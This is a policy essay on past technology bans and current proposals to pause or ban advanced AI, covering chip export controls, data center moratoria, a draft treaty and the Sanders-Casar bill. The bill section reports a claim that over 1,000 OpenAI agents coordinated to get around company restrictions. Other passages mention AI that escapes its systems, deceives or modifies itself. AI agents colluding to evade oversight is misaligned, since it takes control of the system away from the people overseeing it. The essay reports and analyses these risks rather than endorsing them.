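In May 2019 San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its police and other departments from using facial recognition. More than a dozen local governments followed, including Oakland, Boston and Minneapolis. Supporters of these bans worried that the software made more mistakes with dark-skinned faces, and that even accurate software would let police track people wherever they went.

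San Francisco's ban unintentionally covered the face-unlocking feature on city employees' iPhones, so the city had to amend it before the end of the year.

Some bans on police use of facial recognition didn't last. New Orleans adopted one in December 2020, but after a sharp rise in murders, the city council voted in July 2022 to let police use the technology to investigate violent crimes. In 2021, Virginia barred local police from using it without specific approval from the legislature, then replaced that rule a year later with one that allows many uses. As with landmines in eastern Europe, support weakened when people felt less safe.

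Police also found ways around the rules. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco officers had asked outside agencies to run facial recognition searches for them at least five times. In 2025 it reported that New Orleans police had received automatic alerts for two years from a private network of cameras that scanned faces in the street. Even the city's loosened rules did not appear to allow this.

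The five known requests violated San Francisco's ban, but that is a small number for a big city's police force, so the ban probably reduced use a good deal. It was hard to enforce because the software remained legal and common elsewhere, and an officer could get around the ban by emailing a photograph to a colleague in another town.

### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced an order against ChatGPT over privacy concerns. The order had little to do with the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, published nine days earlier. The authority used an emergency power under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation that lets regulators temporarily stop a company from processing personal data. It objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for training on it, and did not check users' ages, and that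 ChatGPT produced false statements about real people. OpenAI responded by blocking access from Italy.

On 11 April the authority published a list of changes that would end the order. OpenAI made enough of them to restore the service on 28 April. It explained its use of data more clearly, let Europeans object to training on their data, and asked Italian users to confirm their age. The authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, but a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026.

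*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the output of programmers in Italy with that of programmers in other European countries. Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two business days after the block and then recovered. Use of tools for evading internet restrictions rose, which probably explains some of the recovery.

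Unlike the pause letter, the order had a clear condition for ending it, which one company could meet within weeks. It worked because OpenAI wanted Italian customers. When the same authority acted against the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, DeepSeek replied that European law did not apply to it, and anyone in Italy could still download its model weights from other sites. Neither order restricted what the companies could build.

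### American controls on AI chips

The most ambitious restriction on AI so far uses a chokepoint, a scarce input with few suppliers. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to export the most advanced AI chips, and much of the equipment for making them, to China. It needed no new law because Congress had already given it broad powers over exports. The stated aim was to keep China from using the chips for weapons and surveillance.

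Nvidia responded by making versions for China that stayed just within the limits. The first rule depended partly on how fast chips could exchange data, so Nvidia reduced that speed and sold the slower chip as the H800. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train V3, then built on it to make R1, the reasoning model that made the company famous in January 2025. The department extended the rule to cover the H800 in October 2023, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20.

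American policy on the H20 and its successors has since changed several times. The Trump administration blocked sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200 if the government received 25 percent. Selling exemptions from a rule makes it hard to describe as a security measure, and other countries may hesitate to copy a policy that can change so quickly.

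Smuggling is also a serious problem. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because they relied on scattered reports and court cases. For comparison, an American official told Congress that Huawei, China's main producer, could make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to illegally export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips.

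Chinese companies could also legally rent the chips in data centers outside China, because the controls applied to shipping hardware and mostly not to using it over the internet. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, exporters now need a licence for advanced chips going to data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule is too new to judge, but regulators will have to find out who a data center's customers are, which is harder than counting chips at a border.

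The controls have hurt Chinese developers without stopping them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Yet the best Chinese open-weight models are only months behind the best American ones. The controls also gave China a stronger reason to develop its own chips, and its government has discouraged companies from buying even the Nvidia products that Washington allows. Chinese models would probably be better if their developers could buy as many chips as they wanted, but nobody can say by how much.

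The chip controls show that one government can limit a rival's access to AI hardware for years, although imperfectly. They are easy to misread as a precedent for restraint, because they don't limit how much computing power American companies can use, and when chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell to other customers the chips it can't sell in China. The controls were meant to help the United States win a race, and they could make it harder to get China to agree to slow down.

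### Data center moratoria

On 14 July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul made New York the first American state to pause permits for large data centers. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) explains that her order covers sites of at least 50 megawatts. The state's environmental agency will not decide applications for these sites until officials finish studying data centers' effects, which Hochul expects to take at most a year. Applications that were already complete can proceed, and local permits are unaffected, so the headline of the Associated Press' *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026) slightly overstates the pause.

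In her announcement, carried in WebWire's *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*, Hochul based the pause on concerns about electricity bills, the power grid, water and local communities, not fear of advanced AI. She promised to lift it once new standards are final. The order even exempts Empire AI, a consortium the state created for AI research.

State legislators want to go further than Hochul's order. On 4 June, before she issued it, they passed a bill that would impose a one-year moratorium. The vote was 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. Anna Kelles, one of the legislators, explains in *Data Center Moratorium Executive Order Response* that the bill covers data centers of 20 megawatts or more and would make data centers pay the electricity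 and water costs they create. It would exempt projects already under construction. Dalban (2026) reports in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* that the bill had not yet reached Hochul in early December. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium in April, but the governor vetoed it.

Local governments have been much more active, enacting over 530 laws to ban or restrict data centers by August, according to a count cited in Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?* In June, voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a ban by 86 percent to 14 (CP&DR, *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results*).

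On 3 November voters favored tighter control of data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*, counts five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoria among the approved measures. Including earlier votes, the year's total was 46 of 47. Nine of the November measures were nonbinding, and data center measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already organized, so the results overstate how hostile the average American town is. But opposition is clearly widespread. A Gallup poll cited in Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale* found that nearly three-fourths of Americans oppose data centers in their own area.

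Trapnell (2026) reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* that voters worried mainly about water, electricity, land and noise. City officials give similar reasons. Greenwood (2026) reports in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* that Boise, Idaho, adopted a moratorium on very large data centers a week after the election, although nobody had applied to build one there. People who fear advanced AI may welcome these measures, but the same voters might not support a limit on AI itself. A company could address most of their objections by supplying its own power, using little water and building somewhere remote.

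Local moratoria have hardly slowed data center construction so far. SemiAnalysis, a research company that sells data on the industry, checked the affected projects individually in October. It expected delays to about 2.3 of the 21 gigawatts planned in places with moratoria, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. SemiAnalysis projects that 38 gigawatts will open nationwide in 2027. Many moratoria came too late or did not cover the permits that a project still needed. The review left out a permit pause by the state environmental regulator in Texas, which could matter more than all the local rules.

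The effect could grow. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) estimates that builders had already started about three-quarters of the capacity due in 2027 in the 20 leading states. They had not started most of the 62 gigawatts the paper forecasts for 2028, and it calls a long moratorium in Texas the biggest risk to the 2028 forecast.

Developers who can't build in one place may go elsewhere, as European plant biotechnology did. The AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums* supports a federal moratorium partly for this reason. Opponents of local moratoria make the same prediction. One, quoted in Carolina Journal's *Local data center moratoriums may carry statewide consequences*, expects a moratorium to delay a project or push it to a neighboring area without reducing demand. Nobody seems to have measured how many projects have moved, but these forecasts are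 plausible because a company can train a model far from the people who will use it. New York is also a small market. It and New Jersey together had 657 megawatts of data center capacity in operation at the end of 2025, compared with 11,275 in Virginia.

Moving a large data center project still takes time, since the developer needs new land and a new grid connection. If only a few places refuse these projects, AI companies will probably lose some months and some money. If Texas and several other large states refused them for years, AI development might slow noticeably, even though hardly anyone had voted to slow it.

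### Is any level of capability illegal?

Existing laws restrict what people do with AI, who can buy the chips, and where companies can build. No known law forbids a company from developing a model because it would be too capable.

Several laws use compute thresholds to decide which developers of the most powerful models have extra duties. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP must normally notify the European Commission, test the model for serious risks, report incidents and protect the weights. California's 2025 law on frontier AI starts at 10²⁶ FLOP and mainly requires developers to publish their safety plans and report dangerous incidents. China requires many public chatbots to pass a government review before release, but the review is largely about content and does not apply to models that a company keeps for its own research.

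New York came closer to a ban. In June 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have forbidden large developers to release a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a hundred deaths. Governor Hochul signed the act that December only after legislators agreed to remove this prohibition and bring the act close to California's law. Even the original version would have restricted only the release of models, not their training.

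In January 2025 the Biden administration also issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, two days before companies had to comply.

The European Commission now has the strongest power over a whole model. Since August 2026 it has been able to make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, for example if the developer fails to deal with a serious risk. That could keep a dangerous model off the European market, but the developer could still train and use it elsewhere.

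## How do current proposals to ban or pause advanced AI use the precedents?

Existing laws don't limit how capable a model companies can develop. Several recent proposals would, and they use past bans in very different ways. Some copy whole mechanisms from arms control treaties, while others do little more than compare AI to nuclear weapons. For proposals that cite no precedent, the table gives the closest one.

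| Proposal | What would stop | Who would enforce it | What would end it | Closest precedent | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and some AI research | The United States and China, through a technical body | Agreement between the two | Nuclear and chemical arms treaties | Risk-management moratorium |
| Sanders-Casar ban | Building or deploying superintelligence | A new federal department | Nothing | Laws against private nuclear weapons | Prohibition |
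| Sanders-Casar pause | Developing systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more | The same department | The department has its staff and rules | Companies' own promises to pause | Risk-management moratorium |
| ControlAI's plan | Superintelligence, and AI that improves AI | National regulators and an international body | At least 20 years, then proof of control | Nuclear inspections | Risk-management moratorium |
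| Employees' statement | Nothing yet | Nobody yet | Not applicable | Research on detecting nuclear tests | Preparation for a moratorium |
| Amodei's waiting period | Using a new model to develop the next one | The US government, under a new law | 60 to 90 days | The wait before American drug trials | Risk-management moratorium |
| Public Citizen's lawsuit | Developing the most advanced models | A California court | A later ruling or a settlement | The 1984 order against frost-resistant bacteria | Court injunction |

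### A treaty assembled from older treaties

The most thorough attempt to base an AI ban on past ones is the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025. Nearly all of its fifteen articles have notes on the treaties or laws behind them. Scher and colleagues caution that a precedent shows that governments can adopt a mechanism, but not that it will work.

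The draft limits new training to 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the 10²⁴ limit. Nobody can take back the ones whose weights are public, but governments could try to stop people from improving them much.

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. Scher and colleagues chose this limit so that a small hidden cluster would be of little use. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, the threshold for monitoring, and two years to reach 10²⁴.

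| Articles | Main rules | Precedents cited |
|---|---|---|
| I: purpose | Nobody develops superintelligence or helps others do so | The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the ban on blinding lasers |
| III: governance | The United States and China run a council that oversees a technical body | The nuclear agency's board, and Taiwan's acceptance of nuclear inspections without treaty membership |
| IV: training | Limits in FLOP | A 1974 limit on underground nuclear tests, the 1922 naval treaty, and the 1991 START treaty on nuclear arsenals |
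| V: existing chips | Owners declare large clusters and move them if necessary | Inventories of warships and missiles, and inspections of chemical weapons plants |
| VI: new chips | Inspectors follow chips from the factory, and non-members can't buy them | Monitoring of missile factories, and Cold War export controls |
| VII: use of chips | Inspectors, cameras and sensors check what chips are doing | Nuclear inspections, shared data from missile tests, and inspectors in American slaughterhouses |
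| VIII and IX: research | Governments ban some work and keep track of researchers | Atomic secrecy, patent secrecy, Asilomar, and jobs for former Soviet weapons scientists |
| X and XI: suspected cheating | Short-notice inspections, protection for whistleblowers, and sanctions | The Chemical Weapons Convention, and visas for Cold War defectors |
| XII: force | Members may sabotage or bomb a forbidden project as a last resort | Sanctions, cyberattacks and air strikes against Iran, and the 1998 bombing of Iraq |
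| XIII and XIV: updates | Officials test permitted models, and members review the treaty every three years | Missile test data, and reviews of the nuclear and biological weapons treaties |
| XV: withdrawal | A departing state gives a year's notice and gives up its large chip clusters | Exit clauses in earlier treaties, and sanctions on North Korea |

The 1974 limit on underground nuclear tests is the closest match to a compute threshold, and its history is discouraging because the two governments agreed on a clear number but lacked a measurement they both trusted. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to explode devices larger than 150 kilotons underground. The treaty took effect only in 1990, largely because American officials doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately from a distance. For years they accused Moscow of exceeding the limit, while many seismologists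 thought the officials were overestimating the size of the explosions.

The draft also weakens an inspection mechanism it borrows from the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under the convention, a member's request for a short-notice inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. The AI draft requires every council member to agree to an inspection, and the first two members would be the United States and China. Either could block an inspection of its own laboratories, much as the Soviet Union could have vetoed a complaint about its germ weapons. Both countries would still have spies and satellites, and inspectors would already be present at declared sites, but surprise inspections would matter most at secret sites.

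The precedents for restricting research are weaker than those for monitoring hardware. The draft would forbid significantly improving training methods for general-purpose AI, developing ways to train across many hidden sites, and developing better AI chips. Governments would track where scientists worked, and foreign officials could interview them. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, so tracking them may be feasible.

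Atomic secrecy began in a government program, and the Asilomar scientists gave up a few experiments for months. Neither case resembles shutting down the main work of a rich commercial industry for what could be decades. A more encouraging example is the international center that, from 1994, paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research. But it was competing with employers in a collapsing economy, while a similar program for AI researchers would have to compete with some of the highest salaries in the world.

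Scher and colleagues seem to have learned the most from treaties that members left. Finland and Poland could leave the landmine ban with six months' notice and resume using the weapons. A state that left the proposed AI agreement would have a year to disable or hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, and other members could attack it if it later tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go beyond earlier exit clauses. The attacks they cite as precedents were all against countries without nuclear weapons. A threat by the United States or China to bomb the other's data centers would be much harder to believe and much more dangerous to carry out.

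The agreement would have unlimited duration, but its drafters describe it as a halt until superintelligence can be developed safely. They suggest conditions for lifting it that are not in the treaty text, including years of demonstrated success in alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend). Since the council can amend the agreement only by consensus, either government could keep the limits in place after the other thought them unnecessary. The whaling moratorium similarly stayed in place after its scientific report.

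Scher and colleagues concede that governments don't yet have the political will for such an agreement, and that it would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead in the field. They want a text ready for when leaders become alarmed and there is an opening for new policy, which Kingdon called a policy window.

### The Sanders-Casar bill

On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. The ban would forbid anyone in the United States to build or deploy superintelligence. The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. It would cover systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). After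 the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Bernie Sanders's Senate office cites a July incident in which more than 1,000 of OpenAI's agents coordinated to get around the company's restrictions, and says that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it. The office also uses AI companies' past promises as a kind of precedent. Meta had said it would "stop development" of AI that it could not operate safely, OpenAI had said it would "halt further development", and Anthropic had made a similar promise in 2023. Sanders argues that the law should hold them to those promises.

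Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* proposes up to 20 years in prison and a "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving the company. They describe the prison term as similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Federal law does set a 20-year maximum for helping a foreign terrorist power's weapons program. But since 2004, anyone who makes an atomic weapon without authority has faced at least 25 years, which is more than the bill's maximum.

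The pause depends on a condition that the executive branch controls. A president who disliked the law could end the pause early by appointing officials who quickly wrote weak rules, and one who wanted AI development to stop could prolong it by leaving the department short of staff. California's nuclear moratorium has lasted fifty years because it also depends on a federal decision that never came. In March, Sanders introduced an earlier Senate bill with a similar condition. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would have stopped the construction of new data centers until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI.

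Even a cooperative government would need time to set up an agency. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a much smaller agency, opened a year after Congress created it in 2010. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. The Sanders-Casar bill would require the government to seek international agreements, but American companies would have to comply without waiting for one. Casar acknowledged this objection, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

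Fortune's *"It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down'"* (2026) reports that the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much less sweeping rules. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that wants stronger safeguards, praised its sponsors but called for "a more measured approach". If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its session ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

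### What would count as superintelligence?

The cloning bills of 1998 show how much can depend on a definition. Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could have argued that some models on sale already met that definition. The text they introduced three weeks later is narrower. As Stan describes it, the definition covers systems that outperform humans in most domains or tasks, or that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

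Sanders and Casar define superintelligence by what it can do, so a company can't escape their ban by inventing a new training method. In this respect, their proposal is better drafted than Clinton's cloning bill, which named a single technique.

Senator Hatch complained in 1998 that a bill to ban cloned embryos did not define "embryo", and "human cognitive performance" is at least as vague. It could mean that of an average adult, the best expert in each field, or a large team of experts. People would also disagree about how to divide thought into domains and count them. American courts can strike down a criminal law that doesn't give fair notice of what it forbids, and they would probably look closely at a law that carries a 20-year sentence.

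It would also be hard to know when someone had broken the law. A laboratory can show that a baby is a clone by comparing DNA, but nobody can safely test whether an AI system could disempower humanity by letting it try. So a company might violate the ban before the company or the government realized it had.

The bill relies on warning signs, which it calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include an AI system's ability to help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. This approach resembles Senator Bond's case for banning cloned embryos as well as cloned babies.

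A ban on precursors can easily cover too much, as Bond's bill did. Current models can already deceive people, and an ordinary software agent that edits its own settings arguably modifies its own functions. Roll Call reports that the bill would ban systems with these traits. Such a ban could outlaw many products people already use. Stan instead describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. This approach would leave the decision to officials, who could adjust it as they learned more but could also ignore the warnings.

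The draft by Scher and colleagues avoids some of this trouble. It also defines superintelligence by its ability to destroy humanity, but it presumes that any unauthorized training above the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors would need to prove only how much computing a developer had used. However, the rule would forbid many harmless models, and the limits would have to fall as training became more efficient.

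### Companies and their employees

By the end of 2026, the July statement *Pacing the Frontier* had signatures from 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing automated AI research, but did not call for a pause. The statement has no threshold and does not specify who would use the tools or when.

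There is a good precedent for building verification tools first, even if it may sound like a way of putting off the decision. In 1976 an international group of seismologists began designing a network to detect nuclear explosions, although governments were far from agreeing to a complete test ban. The group ran several worldwide trials over the next two decades, and negotiators already had much of the monitoring system when they wrote the 1996 treaty. However, AI developers may not have twenty years, and research on verification can't make rival governments want an agreement.

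Many signatories fear being the only ones to slow down. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, thinks pacing will work only if countries do it together and warns that doing it badly could make things worse.

Anthropic had proposed something similar in June. Its co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads its research institute, called for a way for companies and governments to slow or temporarily pause frontier development together, according to Quartz (2026). Laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and others would have to be able to verify that they had, according to a summary on a Fudan University website. In Herzog and Parson's terms, the proposal is structured like a bargaining moratorium, since each party stops only if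 its rivals do, but its purpose is to manage a risk.

The proposals of 30 November are more specific. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Amodei wants Congress to require risk assessments, independent audits and outside evaluators inside the laboratories. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The government could also block a training run or a release.

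American drug law has a similar waiting period. A company that wants to test a new drug on people must file an application and wait 30 days, while the Food and Drug Administration decides whether to put the trial on hold. The agency used this power to claim control over human cloning in 1998. Nobody has to agree on when a fixed wait should end, so it can't drag on as the European halt on modified crops did. But it ends whether or not anyone has shown that the model is safe. Its value therefore depends on whether evaluators can find serious problems within three months and whether officials are willing to use their power to block a model.

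Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to a tree in *The Lord of the Rings* that takes a day to say hello. A 90-day wait would give institutions this slow very little time to write new rules, so the government would need most of its evaluators, tests and powers in place before the wait began.

OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. Laboratories would have to prove that their safeguards worked before crossing the next threshold. The proposal is closer to licensing than to a ban. It has the same definition problem as the Sanders-Casar bill, because someone would have to measure the gap between AI and human intelligence.

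Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI. Such a pact could serve as a framework treaty, like the 1985 agreement on the ozone layer. That agreement did not limit any chemicals, and a pact that only stated this principle would likewise not limit any AI models until governments added more precise rules.

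### Are the leading companies protecting themselves?

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, accuses Amodei of "regulatory capture", which means using regulation to protect established companies. He argues that audits and assessments are fixed costs that a large laboratory with one family of models can afford, but a business that adapts many small models for its own use cannot.

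Past bans give this suspicion some support. DuPont expected to profit from substitutes when it endorsed limits on CFCs, and the biotechnology industry used a voluntary moratorium and a federal agency's claim of authority to head off a stricter cloning law. Companies often favor rules they can tolerate but their competitors can't. Yet the limits on CFCs were a good idea. DuPont's motives were a reason to check the evidence on ozone independently, which scientists did.

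Sacks's objection is strongest against rules that would apply to everyone. Congress could largely meet it by regulating only the biggest training runs, as Californian and European laws already do for some duties. Small companies rarely train models at that scale. But as VandeHei and Allen point out, safety advocates also worry about smaller models that people can download and strip of their safeguards. A law that also covered those models would burden many of the businesses Sacks wants to protect.

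### A treaty campaign and a lawsuit

ControlAI, a London nonprofit, is campaigning for an international ban on superintelligence. In 2024 its director, Andrea Miotti, and three co-authors published *A Narrow Path*, a plan to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. Governments would first forbid AI that improves other AI or can escape from the systems it runs on, and require licences for powerful models. They would then set up an international body to enforce common limits.

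A 20-year term is unusually long for a moratorium, but restrictions on landmines and nuclear tests have lasted longer. A fixed end date is easier to apply than a condition such as scientific consensus, though 20 years is a guess about how long the safety research will take.

ControlAI has concentrated on persuading individual politicians. By December 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians had supported its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems, though such rules could fall well short of a ban. The campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions also relied on sympathetic politicians in medium-sized countries, which could conclude a treaty without the great powers. A superintelligence treaty without the United States and China would not bind most of the leading AI companies, though it could add to the political pressure on them.

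On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen, an American consumer group, and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to Claims Journal, the plaintiffs want to use California's laws against unfair business practices to block further development of the most advanced models. They cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

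California's main law of this kind lets judges order a company to stop an unlawful, unfair or fraudulent practice, and courts can interpret "unfair" broadly. Since 2004, however, private plaintiffs have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice, which is hard to do in a case about a future catastrophe. The state's supreme court made this easier for organizations in 2023 by ruling that staff time spent countering a practice can count as a loss.

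The closest precedent is Judge Sirica's 1984 order against the potato field test, but he was enforcing a law that required an environmental study. No comparable law requires a study before a company trains an AI model. A California judge would have to decide that the development itself is unfair and then define which models are too advanced. Even a temporary order would be remarkable, and the companies would certainly appeal.

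### Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He called AI development a race in which "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and said the United States was far ahead of China. A year earlier his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told the Security Council that the administration totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI.

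If Trump is right that one country will win the AI race, an agreement that China secretly broke could be worse than no agreement. The Soviet germ weapons program shows that a government can sign a ban and then expand the work it forbids. An international agency could also let rivals make decisions about an American industry. But Trump's argument leaves out the possibility that the winner loses control of what it built, which is the main reason the companies and their employees want to slow down.

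The positions of 1946 are now reversed, because the leading country is the one that objects to international control.

China's government has been friendlier to international rules, but it hasn't proposed a pause. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 says that AI should always remain under human control. It also opposes exclusive groups and technological barriers that stop other countries from developing AI, a clear reference to American chip controls. In July 2025 China published an action plan for global AI governance and proposed a world AI cooperation organization, possibly based in Shanghai. These plans emphasize sharing the technology with poorer countries.

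Parts of Scher and colleagues' draft would suit China better than the present situation, because China would have equal power on the council and could veto any decision. But the draft would also stop research on better AI chips and require American consent for China to import the equipment to make them, which would preserve the chip-making lead of the United States and its allies. Chinese officials could object, as Gromyko did to the Baruch Plan, that the side with the advantage would keep it while everyone else stopped.

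Sanders and Casar introduced their bill the week President Xi Jinping was in Washington on a state visit. Sanders urged Trump to discuss a ban on superintelligence with Xi. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked for a more modest agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards".

The two governments have reached one narrow agreement on AI before. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side had to give up anything it wanted, and neither can inspect the other's command systems to verify compliance.

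The next step might be a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, which Amodei thinks would be the easiest international agreement to reach. Governments could adopt it through the Security Council, following the model of Resolution 1540, which already requires every state to stop private groups from making such weapons. The United States and China would be restricting criminals and terrorists rather than themselves. In September 2025, Trump told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system.

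The case against such an agreement is that it might change little. The convention already forbids states to make biological weapons by any method, but nobody can check whether they comply. A promise not to use AI for this purpose would be even harder to verify, because the same model can help design a vaccine or a pathogen. Governments might also treat the agreement as proof that they had dealt with AI. It would be most useful if it required every country to make companies test whether their models can help make biological weapons and protect the weights from theft, because inspectors could check both.
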